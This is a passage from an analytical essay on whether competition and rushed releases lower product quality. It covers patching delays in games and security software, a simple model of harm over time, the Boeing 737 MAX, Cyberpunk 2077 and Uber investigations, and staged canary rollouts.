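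Games are the only software among the products discussed here, but the evidence on them is the weakest on whether extra time improves quality. It is more useful for showing that competition can also delay releases. Grewal and colleagues cite research by Engelstätter and Ward, who found that a publisher can earn more by delaying a game to avoid competing with similar ones. Competition leads companies to race when being first is valuable, but a publisher may prefer to wait when two similar games would split the same week's customers.

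### When competition should improve quality

The usual argument for competition is that a company that releases a bad product will lose customers to good rivals, but can keep most of them if it has no rivals.

A hypothetical company has 200,000 customers, each worth $50 in future profit. Its new version has a serious fault that another month of testing would remove, but the delay would cost $1 million in sales. If customers have nowhere else to go, the fault will drive away 2% of them and cost the company $200,000. If there is a good alternative, it will drive away 20% and cost $2 million. The company will therefore finish testing if it has a rival and release the faulty version if it doesn't.

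But a rival can also make the delay more expensive. If the rival is about to launch and would win many of the new customers, a month's delay might cost $3 million instead of $1 million, and the company would release the faulty version. Competition therefore improves quality when companies lose more by releasing a bad product than by releasing late. In the racing models described earlier, companies lose by being late, but customers have little opportunity to punish a bad product.

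There is good evidence that faults harm the companies responsible. Ball, Macher and Stern cite earlier research that found lower market share and less consumer confidence after recalls. Their own results suggest that a recall also delays a company's next product and gives competitors an opening. A company that expects these effects has more reason to test. But this evidence doesn't show that companies with more rivals have fewer faults, and among generic drugs, serious recalls were more common where companies had more rivals.

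Prices may help to explain why. Reviewing earlier research, Ball, Shah and Wowak report that competition clearly improves quality where regulators set prices, since companies can't win customers by charging less. Where companies set their own prices, some studies found that competition raised quality and others that it lowered quality. A free web browser is a little like a product with a regulated price, because its maker can't undercut a rival that charges nothing. The maker has to offer something better, though that could be a new feature instead of fewer crashes.

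Customers also have to notice faults in time to act on them. Patients can't tell by looking at a pill how carefully it was made. Software users quickly notice if a program crashes every hour, but they may not learn for years that it stores their passwords insecurely. Competition should therefore do more to reduce crashes than to reduce security flaws. It may also encourage faster patching, but that helps only after a faulty version has reached users.

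Customers who notice a fault may still be locked in to the product. Switching also doesn't help if every company has rushed its release and the alternatives are just as bad. And if the fault mainly harms other people, customers may have no reason to switch.

Research on protein structures shows that making quality visible isn't enough to reward careful work. Since 2013, the Protein Data Bank has required an automatic quality report before anyone can deposit a structure solved with X-rays, so a poor structure is easy to spot. But most of the credit still goes to whoever publishes first, and a careful scientist who comes second can't make up for that with a better score.

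## Whether patching after release makes up for early release

A patch protects users only after the maker has noticed the fault, a developer has written a fix that works, and users have installed it. People can be harmed at any point before then, so a company that writes good patches in a day may still leave its customers exposed for months. The economic models of patching mostly omit this delay, because in them a firm can repair a share of its defects at a known cost.

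### Noticing the fault

Game developers depend heavily on customers to find faults. Truelove, de Almeida and Ahmed (2021), in *We'll Fix It in Post*, explain that players combine actions in far more ways than automated tests can imitate, and many games therefore go on sale with bugs that nobody finds until people play them. They also cite a 2014 count in which more than a third of big-budget games for the Xbox One, Wii U and PS4 received an update within 24 hours of release. Players can hardly have reported all the faults behind those updates in time, so some studios had probably released games with faults they already knew about.

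Players notice immediately when a game crashes and may complain online the same day, but a security flaw can stay hidden for much longer because an attacker who finds one has good reason to keep it secret. In 2025, criminals exploited a flaw in Oracle's E-Business Suite, which companies use to run their operations. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found evidence of successful attacks from August, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026). Oracle's customers received the extortion emails in September.

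Mandiant's cases also give a rough idea of how long victims take to notice a break-in. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) puts the median at 14 days in 2025, and at 122 days for espionage. Help Net Security reports that organisations took about nine days when they discovered the intruder themselves and 25 when someone else told them. These figures include break-ins that began with a phone call to a help desk, so they don't directly measure how long software faults take to detect. But when attackers find a flaw first, the maker usually can't learn about it from their attacks until a victim notices a break-in.

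### Writing the patch

Competition might speed up repairs even if it also leads companies to release too early. Arora, Forman and colleagues tested this in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (2010), using flaws that several vendors shared, as can happen when different products contain the same code. Such a vendor has reason to hurry because its customers may compare it with a direct rival that patched sooner, and because a patch from any other affected vendor, even one in a different market, can show attackers where the flaw is.

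Arora and colleagues found support for both effects. An earlier version of their paper, *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005), estimated that vendors released a patch 52 days sooner on average because of rivalry and about 24 days sooner because of the threat of disclosure. Vendors with 10% higher sales of a product also patched it about 2.5 days sooner, which fits the idea that a patch is more worthwhile when it benefits more customers.

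A patch for one application can help attackers exploit the same flaw in another. *The Attack of the Clones*, a 2015 study, examined 80 flaws in code that two applications shared. The two patches typically came out 11 days apart, but the gap could be as long as 118 days. Until the second patch came out, attackers could study the first and use what they learned against the unpatched application.

Jo's *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (2024) found what looks like the opposite. Web browser makers patched sooner when the market was more concentrated, though the effect weakened when one firm became too dominant. The published study uses data from 2009 to 2018. An earlier working paper, *The effect of competition intensity on software security* (Jo, 2017), used 586 cases from 2007 to 2016 and found that makers released patches about five days sooner when there was one fewer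 competing browser.

Jo explains this with a model in which browsers are free and users choose among them by security alone. Each maker's best level of security is proportional to

√(1 − B) × √(n − 1) / n,

where n is the number of browsers and B is the share of users who will never switch. If everyone is willing to switch, this comes to 0.50 with two browsers, 0.43 with four and 0.33 with eight. A maker with seven rivals wins fewer extra users by improving its security than a maker with one rival does. With only one browser the result is zero, because users have nowhere else to go. If half of all users will never switch, every figure falls by about 29%, which is why a firm with a large and loyal following has less reason to hurry.

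The two studies measure competition differently. Arora and colleagues counted the vendors that shared a flaw, using many kinds of software from 2000 to 2003. Jo counted the browsers that had more than 0.5% of the market when the maker learned of a flaw, whether or not the others had the same flaw. If a market has just two browsers and both contain the same flaw, there is little competition by Jo's measure, but each maker shares the flaw with a direct rival. From either study's results, we would expect a fast patch in that case, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

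Jo's result is also less certain than the one on shared flaws. About three-quarters of the cases in the 2017 working paper concern Internet Explorer, so they mostly show how Microsoft behaved. Patches also arrived about six days sooner each year for reasons unrelated to the number of browsers, which tended to fall over the decade. If the general improvement was uneven, some of it could easily look like an effect of concentration. The estimates for dominant firms are weaker still, because they are statistically significant in only one of Jo's two types of model, and in that model patches arrive more slowly over time, which contradicts the main results.

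Differences in patching time between companies were much larger than the effect of having one more or one fewer rival. The average patch took 100 days. Jo estimates that, other things being equal, Mozilla and Google each patched their browsers about 23 or 24 days sooner than Microsoft.

Neither study compares companies that released early with companies that waited. The two-firm patching model predicts that the early firm spends more on repairs, but a vendor could respond quickly to a rival's patch whether or not it rushed its own product.

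### When outsiders publish a flaw

Researchers who find a security flaw often tell the software's maker privately and set a date for making it public. The three research programmes that supplied Jo's data normally kept flaws secret for three, four or six months. Jo estimates that patches came about 50 days sooner when flaws became public on schedule rather than later.

Much of that difference may arise because patches cause disclosure. The programmes didn't apply their deadlines strictly, and at least one published a flaw as soon as a patch was out. A maker that patched on day 60 would therefore count as having faced timely disclosure, while one that took 200 days as the programme waited would not, even if neither cared about publicity. The 24-day estimate from Arora and colleagues is probably a better guide, since a maker has little control over how many others share its flaw.

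Disclosure can also hurt users, because attackers read the same announcements. If a deadline leads a vendor to release a patch three weeks sooner, but the flaw becomes public a month before most people install the patch, break-ins could increase overall.

### Whether the patch works

An August 2019 update to the online game Warframe was meant to fix a test that players couldn't finish if they fell off the starting platform. The notes for a September update repeated the line about this fix, so the first attempt had apparently failed. Truelove and colleagues looked for cases like this among 12,122 bug fixes in 723 updates to 30 popular games. A program picked out pairs of lines that were at least 90% alike, and the researchers checked whether each pair described the same bug.

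Crashes came back more often than any other kind of bug, and developers often treated them as more severe. So some of the faults that players mind most are also among the hardest to fix for good. The method probably undercounts failed fixes, because it misses bugs that developers described in different words the second time, and because the researchers left out vague lines such as "fixed a server crash", which appeared in five updates to one game. The developers they surveyed associated persistent bugs with poor code, difficulty testing and trouble reproducing the fault.

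Urgent updates are another sign of trouble. *Studying the urgent updates of popular games on the Steam platform* (Lin, Bezemer and Hassan, 2016) examined 2,419 updates to the 50 most popular games on Steam. An update counted as urgent if it came out on the same day as the previous one or much sooner than usual for that game, or if the developer called it a hotfix. Roughly one update in seven was urgent, and 40 of the 50 games had at least one. The other ten had all received fewer than seven updates.

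The most common reason for an urgent update was a feature that didn't work, which appeared in 64% of the notes, followed by crashes at 39%. But 36% of the notes described a change to the rules of a game, for instance to close a loophole that let players cheat. Only 3% mentioned security.

A study of game updates by Lin and colleagues is weak evidence that releasing often makes patches worse. They compared games that released each fix as soon as it was ready with games that saved up changes for larger updates. In the first group, 93% of games had at least one update released on the same day as another, compared with 40% in the second. They concluded that frequent updating seems to create more emergency updates. But a studio that normally releases every two or three days will sometimes release twice in one day without having broken anything. Developers described only 10% of same-day updates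 as hotfixes, and the two groups didn't differ significantly in the share of their updates that were hotfixes or in the share that came early.

The study is better evidence that patches often need further patches. The true number of these follow-up patches may be higher, because developers don't have to announce every update on Steam. Lin and colleagues also warn that people working in an emergency can easily create new problems. A company that relies on quick patches to make up for a short testing period may therefore rush both the testing and the patches.

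### Whether users install it in time

Users who install a patch immediately risk getting a faulty one, but waiting can leave them open to an attack that the patch would have stopped. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* treats the choice of when to patch as a calculation that weighs both risks. A hospital might reasonably wait a few days to see whether a patch causes problems at other hospitals, but only if attackers are unlikely to strike in the meantime.

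Steam players have to install the latest version of a game before they can play, and they can't undo an update. Every patch, good or bad, therefore reaches everyone who plays the game. Phone users have more freedom, and Lin and colleagues cite research in which only half of users installed app updates automatically.

Organisations are much slower, even with flaws that criminals are known to be using. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a list of such flaws, and Verizon, which publishes an annual report on data breaches, checked how more than 13,000 organisations handled the listed flaws. In 2025 they fully repaired only 26% of them, down from 38% the year before, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* (2026). The median time for a full patch rose from 32 days to 43.

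Some of the data came from Qualys, a security software company. Qualys's *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that 35% of cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% in 2024. About 9% had no near-term prospect of repair. A case probably means one flaw on one machine, which would explain why the median repair time was only nine days. For example, a company that patches 60 of its 100 computers within nine days and the last one on day 43 is exposed for six weeks, even though it patched most of its computers quickly.

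Attackers have become faster. In 2018, the first attack on a flaw came an average of 63 days after the patch was released, according to Google's threat researchers. In 2024 it came an average of 1 day before the patch, and in 2025 an estimated 7 days before, Help Net Security reports.

Installing patches quickly still helps. If attackers first use nine flaws three days after their patches and a tenth flaw 97 days before its patch, the average is −7 days, but anyone who updates within two days still avoids attacks on nine of the ten. The average also leaves out the many flaws that nobody ever attacks. Attacks also continue after a patch arrives. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint Server before Microsoft patched it in July 2025, and three more did so afterwards.

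*The Attack of the Clones* found that patches were installed so slowly that typically no more than 14% of the vulnerable computers had the patch when an exploit appeared. Old versions that people had installed and forgotten could also let an attacker in, even if the version they used every day was up to date. Whether an application updated itself affected how quickly people were protected, so the spread of automatic updating since then has probably helped ordinary users.

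### More flaws than people can fix

The surge in disclosed flaws during 2026, which AI helped cause, is in principle good for users. The flaws were already there, and a software maker that knows about one can repair it before an attacker finds it. But AI that speeds up finding flaws can slow down the steps that follow, such as repairing them, if people can't keep up with the reports.

There are signs that developers and users can't keep up with the flaws found after release. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes programmes for reporting flaws that shut down because they received more reports than they could handle, including one for cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data. In Abbasi's records, the number of cases linked to CISA's list grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Some of this growth may reflect a longer list and more machines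 under observation. Organisations closed more cases in 2025 than in any earlier year, yet the number still open after 28 days rose from 31 million to 184 million over the four years.

The organisations that patched before CISA's warning had the same trouble. In 2025 they patched 63.7 million cases before the warning, 30% more than in the previous year, but their share of the total fell from 16.6% to 12.1%. Abbasi argues that processes that rely on human approval have reached their limit and that only automated repair can close the gap. Qualys has an interest in that conclusion. The four years of data are stronger evidence that the backlog is growing, and they don't rule out that better staffing or simpler approval rules would help.

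AI probably had little to do with the decline in 2025. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's researchers blamed organisations' growing inability to keep up with patching more than AI-assisted attacks, and Kutscher didn't consider 2025 the year when breaches became the direct result of AI. But Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) notes that its data predate the latest frontier models. The surge in disclosures came afterwards, so the people who write and install patches probably have more work now than these figures show.

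### An example with a million users

The effects of these delays add up in a simple way if the risk to each user stays the same:

people harmed ≈ users × monthly risk × (months to notice + months to write the patch + average months to install it)

Suppose a program has a million users, and a fault gives each of them a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm every month. The maker notices after one month and has a working patch ready immediately. By then the fault has harmed 100 people. If half of the users still without the patch install it each month, the average wait is 1.44 months and the fault harms another 144 people, for a total of 244. If everyone installs it within a day, the total is about 103.

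| How users update | Noticed after half a month | Noticed after one month | Noticed after three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the remaining users each month | 194 | 244 | 444 |
| Everyone within a day | 53 | 103 | 303 |

When users update slowly, delay in installing the patch causes more harm than delay in detecting the fault. If everyone updates within a day, 97% of the harm happens before the maker knows about the fault. Halving the detection time would then cut total harm almost in half, while installing the patch in an hour instead of a day would spare about three people.

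With a million users, the fault in this example harms someone every seven hours on average, so the maker has many chances to notice it sooner. If a month passes before the maker hears about it, victims aren't reporting the harm, don't know that the program caused it, or are sending reports that nobody reads.

If the first patch doesn't work and the maker takes another month to find out, the fault will harm another 100 people, however quickly users update.

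Faster detection can also fail to help if it leaves users with too many patches to install. If AI halves the time it takes to notice a fault, but users are so overloaded that only half of those who haven't yet updated do so every two months, the total rises from 244 to 339.

The risk from a security flaw may jump when its patch comes out, because attackers can study the patch. If the risk rises tenfold, the total is about 1,540 people with slow updating and about 133 with fast updating. Installing the patch quickly then matters far more than detecting the flaw quickly, unless attackers had already found the flaw.

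The example also shows when releasing early is a reasonable gamble. Suppose the company could have spent another month testing the program with 1,000 people. The test would have had only about a 10% chance of revealing a fault this rare, so the delay would probably have achieved nothing except to make users wait. But if the fault harmed one user in 100 each month, the testers would almost certainly have found it. Without that test, the fault would harm about 330 people on the first day. Patching is therefore a poor substitute for testing before release when faults are common and serious, but a better one when they are too rare for any affordable test to be likely to find.

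### Harm that no patch reverses

A patch prevents further harm but doesn't undo the harm already done. Biologists could recover most of the quality lost in rushed protein structures by redoing the work. But if the criminals who wrote to Oracle's customers had stolen documents, as they claimed, repairing the software couldn't make those documents secret again.

Patching a vulnerability also does not remove an attacker who has already used it to get in. Kutscher describes a malicious program called BRICKSTORM that attackers install on network equipment, where it routinely survives restarts and standard attempts to clean up. In some cases it remained for nearly 400 days. Organisations often keep activity records for only 90 days, so by the time they discover the program they may be unable to tell how the attacker got in or what else they reached. Other attackers destroy the backups that victims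 need to recover. In one case they wiped millions of backup objects from cloud storage, according to Help Net Security.

Physical injury is the clearest example of harm that a patch can't undo. If faulty software in a heart device injures a patient, the maker can fix the software for later patients but can't reverse the injury.

Lost trust is harder to measure. Truelove and colleagues mention games whose bugs led to lost sales, damaged reputations and lawsuits. A later fix may not bring the customers back. Lost trust can also make later patches less effective, because someone who loses a day's work to a bad update may turn off automatic updates and then miss the patch for a serious security flaw.

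## What investigations of rushed launches found

Data on patches and recalls can show how long faults last, but seldom why a company released a faulty product. Investigators who can read internal emails and test records sometimes find out. Three cases with good records are the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, the video game Cyberpunk 2077 and an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The evidence that rushing was to blame differs a lot between them, though people often describe all three as the result of a rush.

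### How competition shaped the 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. Democratic staff wrote it, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But much of the evidence comes from Boeing's own documents and managers, so the dispute casts more doubt on the report's conclusions than on its facts.

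In December 2010, Boeing's main competitor, Airbus, launched the A320neo, which promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. A month later, the head of Boeing's airliner business told employees that Boeing would probably design a new small aircraft rather than put new engines on the 737. In July 2011, American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus. By the end of August, Boeing had committed to the re-engined 737. One industry analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design. The committee cites a New York Times article for the best-known part of the story, a phone call in which American's chief executive warned his counterpart at Boeing about the Airbus order.

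Competition therefore affected the aircraft's design before it could affect the length of testing. The new engines were larger and had to sit further forward and higher on the wings, which changed how the aircraft handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor measuring the angle of the oncoming air. In both crashes the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down until the pilots could no longer recover.

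The committee found a lot of pressure to cut costs and stay on schedule. In 2012, Boeing cut 2,000 hours from testing whether changes had broken the aircraft's electronics. Senior managers also kept a countdown clock in their conference room, though the program's former head said it counted down only to the first power-up and the first flight.

More testing might not have prevented the crashes, because Boeing had already found part of the problem. In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. In 2015, a Boeing employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in 2016 another asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. The chief project engineer approved a more powerful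 version of MCAS in March 2016. He told the committee that he hadn't known then about the single sensor, the repeated activation or the simulator result.

The clearest commercial influence was Boeing's agreement to cut the price of each aircraft for Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if pilots who already flew the previous 737 needed simulator training for the MAX. With 200 firm orders and options for 191 more, that could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might lead to more certification work and training. Hours after managers approved the stronger version of MCAS in 2016, Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign. The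 committee couldn't tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

This pressure came from sales terms rather than a release date. Boeing would have had the same reason to avoid simulator training even if it had taken two more years to finish the aircraft.

### Failures with other causes

The FAA lets some Boeing employees check on its behalf that designs meet its rules. At least four of these employees knew about the 10-second simulator result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they perceived "undue pressure". Competition may have made that pressure worse, but employees who judge their employer's work have a conflict of interest even if the employer has no rivals.

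Maintenance and record-keeping also contributed to the first crash. The day before, a mechanic at the Indonesian airline Lion Air fitted the aircraft with a refurbished sensor. MCAS activated wrongly on the next flight, but a third pilot in the cockpit worked out how to cut the power to the control that was pushing the nose down. The captain didn't record this step in the maintenance log, so the crew that crashed the following day didn't know about it.

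Haste can't explain why Boeing planned to wait three years to fix another fault in the MAX. The plane was supposed to have an alert that told pilots when its two sensors disagreed, but the alert didn't work on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing identified the problem in August 2017 and planned to correct it with a software update in 2020, alongside the launch of a new model. It didn't tell airlines until after the first crash, by which time it had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault. The FAA considered the alert unnecessary for meeting its safety rules, so it is uncertain how much a working one would have helped.

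### The repair between the two crashes

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 29, 2018 | Lion Air flight 610 crashes, killing 189 people |
| November 6–7 | Boeing and the FAA issue advice to pilots that doesn't mention MCAS by name |
| November 10 | Boeing describes MCAS in a message to airlines |
| December | The FAA estimates that without a repair, MCAS could cause 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime |
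| January 30, 2019 | Boeing argues that pilots need only printed material about MCAS |
| March 1 | The FAA warns Boeing that the changed software may require more training than that |
| March 10 | Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashes, killing 157 people |
| March 13 | The FAA grounds the MAX, after China, the European Union and Canada |

Boeing and the FAA identified the faulty system within about two weeks of the first crash, so slow detection doesn't explain the second. When the second crash happened, 132 days after the first, Boeing was still working on the repair and the FAA was letting airlines keep flying the plane.

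The FAA's estimate may help explain why it took that risk. If 15 crashes were spread evenly over roughly 40 years, the chance of at least one in any 132 days would be about 13%. The chance would have been lower in early 2019, because Boeing had delivered only a small part of the eventual fleet. The second crash suggests the estimate was too low, though one event can't prove it. Grounding the aircraft could have removed the risk, so even a much smaller one would have been hard to justify.

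The MAX was still out of service 18 months after the second crash, when the committee published its findings, though many people had expected a quick software fix. By then, Boeing planned to have MCAS use both sensors and to stop it from activating repeatedly. Boeing also recommended the simulator training it had spent years trying to avoid.

### What CD Projekt knew about Cyberpunk 2077

The Polish company CD Projekt released Cyberpunk 2077 on December 10, 2020. It had planned to release the game in April, then September, then November, GamesIndustry.biz reports. The game ran fairly well on powerful PCs, but on older consoles it often crashed and performed badly. Critics' early scores averaged 52 out of 100 on PlayStation and 55 on Xbox, though from only a dozen reviews in all. Eight days after launch, Sony stopped selling the game in its online store and offered full refunds, according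 to DW.

The best evidence about what went wrong comes from the company itself, which had an interest in how investors and customers saw the launch. When CD Projekt (2020) announced the last delay in October, its joint chief executive said that the game was ready for PCs but needed more work on older consoles. He admitted that the developers had combined too many parts late in development and should have had playable versions earlier. Another manager said that the company hadn't considered releasing on some machines before others, partly because a single launch was convenient for marketing. Releasing on PCs first would have given developers more time to work on the older-console version, which was the worst, before customers received it.

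On another call four days after the launch, CD Projekt's joint chief executive said that after three delays, the board had been too focused on releasing the game and had "ignored the signals" that the console version needed more time (CD Projekt, 2020). The pandemic had also reduced the number of outside testers, who couldn't work from home, but he didn't consider this a major cause.

A month later, the company's game studio, CD Projekt Red, gave an explanation that put less blame on the board. In *Our Commitment to Quality* (2021), the studio said that its tests hadn't revealed many of the crashes players experienced. Both explanations could be true, since testers might have warned about poor performance and still missed many crashes. But the remedies differ, because more testing could have found the crashes, while acting on the warnings required managers who were willing to delay the release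 again.

Developers also kept changing the console version until the last minute, which left little time to test what customers would get. Reviewers received it only a day or two before the release. An analyst on the December call mentioned more than 8 million advance orders, so many buyers had committed before they could read a review. A company loses less by releasing a faulty product if it has already sold millions of copies.

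It is unclear how much pressure the developers were under. On the December call, a board member denied that there had been more than the "normal pressure" of any release, but DW's *CD Projekt scrambles to save face* mentions reports of intense pressure on developers to finish that year. The commercial concern raised in October was the pre-holiday sales season. An analyst pointed out that a seven-week delay would have pushed the release into early January, a bad time to sell games. This suggests that the sales calendar created time pressure, but it isn't evidence that the company was racing a rival.

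### Who paid until the game was repaired

By the end of 2020, customers had bought an estimated 13.7 million copies of Cyberpunk 2077, and CD Projekt (2021) reported a record annual profit of 1.15 billion zlotys. The company had set aside 8.5 million zlotys, less than 1% of that profit, for refunds that customers requested from it directly.

Game Developer reports a much larger provision of 194.5 million zlotys (about $51 million) and describes it as money for returns. But CD Projekt's finance chief said 145 million of it was for expected settlements with distributors and 40 million for adjustments to orders and sales reports. Some of that money may have covered returned copies, so the full cost of refunds is uncertain.

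The company also lost sales while the game was missing from Sony's store, and much of its staff had to fix it instead of making new games. The company later settled a lawsuit by US investors for $1.85 million.

About 45% of the copies sold in 2020, or roughly 6 million, were for PlayStation and Xbox. People who bought those copies could ask for a refund or wait. Gematsu (2021) reported that a free version for the newest consoles was due in the second half of 2021, but it did not arrive until February 2022. By then the game had received 12 updates. Its ratings and sales eventually recovered, and it had sold more than 30 million copies by late 2024.

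This is a fairly successful repair for a game, because nobody was hurt and buyers who waited got a better product. But the early buyers bore much of the cost of finishing it, while people who bought it years later got the better version immediately. Because the game recovered, a company considering another early release might also expect customers to forgive it eventually.

### Uber's crash before any commercial release

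On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car's automated system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Fortune (2019) reports that the system's designers hadn't allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

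The system wasn't designed to brake in an emergency once it judged a crash unavoidable, and relied on the operator to act. She was looking down towards her phone and turned back to the road about a second before impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them, which left no backup if the automated system and the operator both failed.

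The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to address their overreliance on the automation, all of which the NTSB attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

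Uber later told the NTSB that its improved software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. At 45 miles an hour, or about 20 metres a second, the car would have had 80 metres to stop and needed only about 50 with moderate braking. But engineers can more easily design software to avoid a crash when they know exactly how it happened than to avoid one they haven't foreseen. Uber also turned Volvo's safeguards back on, which it could have done without foreseeing this crash.

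The NTSB didn't list competition or a deadline among the causes of the crash, though some people blame it on a race to develop self-driving cars. The omission is only weak evidence against that claim, because accident investigators may not examine a company's business strategy. Uber had rivals, but showing that it was racing them would take more evidence, such as an email in which a manager refused to restore a safeguard because of a competitor's launch date. Without such evidence, the case shows how a company can harm the public before it has a product to sell, but not that racing was the reason.

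### Why cases give no failure rate

Investigators rarely examine launches that went well, so their findings can't show whether rushed launches fail more often than unhurried ones. Suppose they study ten disasters and find that five followed a rushed launch. Those five would be half of all rushed launches if companies had rushed ten in total, but only 0.5% if they had rushed a thousand, and the investigations would be identical in both cases. The same problem affects lessons from famous failed updates, such as those at CrowdStrike and Knight Capital, and from incidents with AI models.

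The committee notes that schedule and production pressures weren't unique to the MAX. Boeing was reportedly losing tens of millions of dollars on each 787, and that aircraft was also grounded, in 2013, after two battery fires. The NTSB found similar problems with the 787, including flawed safety assumptions and weak FAA oversight. This makes it more believable that Boeing had a wider problem, but investigators examined both aircraft because something had gone wrong. A better comparison would be an aircraft with a good safety record that Boeing developed under similar pressure.

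Warnings are also easier to recognise after a disaster. An engineer's email about a repeated MCAS activation looks decisive to someone who knows about the crashes. But a large project may produce hundreds of worried emails, and most may be false alarms. Investigators don't usually count the false alarms, so they can't tell how often a reasonable manager should have stopped a launch.

A single case can disprove a general claim. The 737 MAX shows that finding a fault before release doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it, and that identifying one soon after release doesn't guarantee a repair in time. Based on these cases, researchers could also measure three things in every launch, including the successful ones: how many serious concerns were still open on release day, how long testers had with the final version, and whether the person who could delay the release had seen the test results.

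## How staged deployment and rollback work in ordinary software

While a company writes a patch, everyone with the faulty version remains at risk. Staged deployment reduces the number of people who have that version, and a rollback can protect them before anyone understands the fault. Google came to rely on both after many outages that began with a new release. It now assumes that any release may contain bugs (Hilton, 2017, *Reliable releases and rollbacks*).

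### From a few users to everyone

A company with a million users might release a new version of its calendar app like this:

1. Its own employees use the new version for a week.
2. It gives the new version to a random 1% of users. The other 99% keep the old version and serve as a control group.
3. It compares crashes, failed requests and response times in the two groups over the same hours.
4. If the new version does worse by more than a limit set in advance, the company stops and returns those users to the old version.
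5. Otherwise it widens the release to 10%, then 50%, then everyone, with the same check each time.

Steps 2 to 5 are a percentage rollout. Engineers often call the first group the canary, after the birds that miners used to detect gas. Google's *Canarying Releases* explains why the control group matters. Without one, a company that switches everyone on Monday and compares the results with Sunday's can't tell a fault from the difference between a working day and a weekend. Choosing users at random also matters, because volunteers may not be typical. Firefox's test channels relied on people willing to run unfinished versions, who may have had unusual machines and habits.

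The company also has to record failures separately for each version. In Google's example, a new version that fails 20% of requests goes to 5% of users. The failure rate for the whole service is then only 1%, which the company could mistake for an ordinary rise in errors.

The limits are hard to set because each added measure can raise a false alarm. If a company checks a dozen independent measures, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a good release has a 46% chance of setting off at least one. Staff who see too many false alarms start to ignore alarms. Google therefore recommends at most a dozen measures, starting with clear signs of trouble such as crashes and checking subtler ones in later, larger stages.

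There is little public data on how many incidents this prevents. The navigation company Waze estimates that this can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that users would notice (Davidovich and Chamley, *Canary analysis*). Waze was judging its own practice, and the estimate appeared on the blog of a cloud provider that helped build the tool.

### How many uses it takes to see a fault

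If a fault occurs in a share p of uses, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent uses is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a rare fault has probability p of occurring in each use, the chance of seeing it at least once reaches 95% after about 3/p uses. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses therefore takes about 300,000 uses to find with that probability. If the calendar app's users each open it ten times a day, a 1% rollout produces 100,000 uses a day and reaches 300,000 in three days.

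That is the easy case, in which the fault is new and staff recognise it the first time. Many faults only make an existing problem more common. If the old version already crashes once in 100,000 uses, a single crash in the new version doesn't show that it is worse, and the company has to wait until there are clearly more crashes than chance would produce. The table shows how long a 1% rollout would need to run to have a 95% chance of detecting each change. In the last two rows, the company also accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm.

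| Effect of the new version | Uses needed | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a recognisable fault, once in 100,000 uses | 300,000 | 3 |
| Doubles a crash rate of 1 in 100,000 | 1.6 million | 16 |
| Raises that crash rate by 20% | 30 million | 300 |

No company would keep a calendar app at a 1% rollout for 300 days, so the developer will either detect the 20% increase at a later stage or miss it.

Releasing a new version to a small share of users first limits the failures that occur while the company reacts to a fault. Suppose the software is used 10 million times a day and the new version fails, on average, once in 100,000 uses. If the company takes a day to notice the failures and withdraw the version, a full release causes about 100 failures in that day and a 1% rollout causes about one. The small stage doesn't reduce the number of failures it takes to reveal the fault. Three failures take an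 average of 300,000 uses, which is three days of use at 1% or 43 minutes with everyone.

### Faults that pass through the stages

The formula holds only if every use has the same independent chance of failing, and some faults depend on the user's device. If the app fails every time on one phone model, and 20 of the million users own that model, a random 1% has only an 18% chance of including any of them. Running the stage for another month won't raise that chance, because the same people are in it.

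Other faults appear only under conditions that a small stage can't produce. A slow database query may cause no trouble until thousands of people run it at once. A fault in how the app handles leap years will affect everyone on February 29, long after the last stage.

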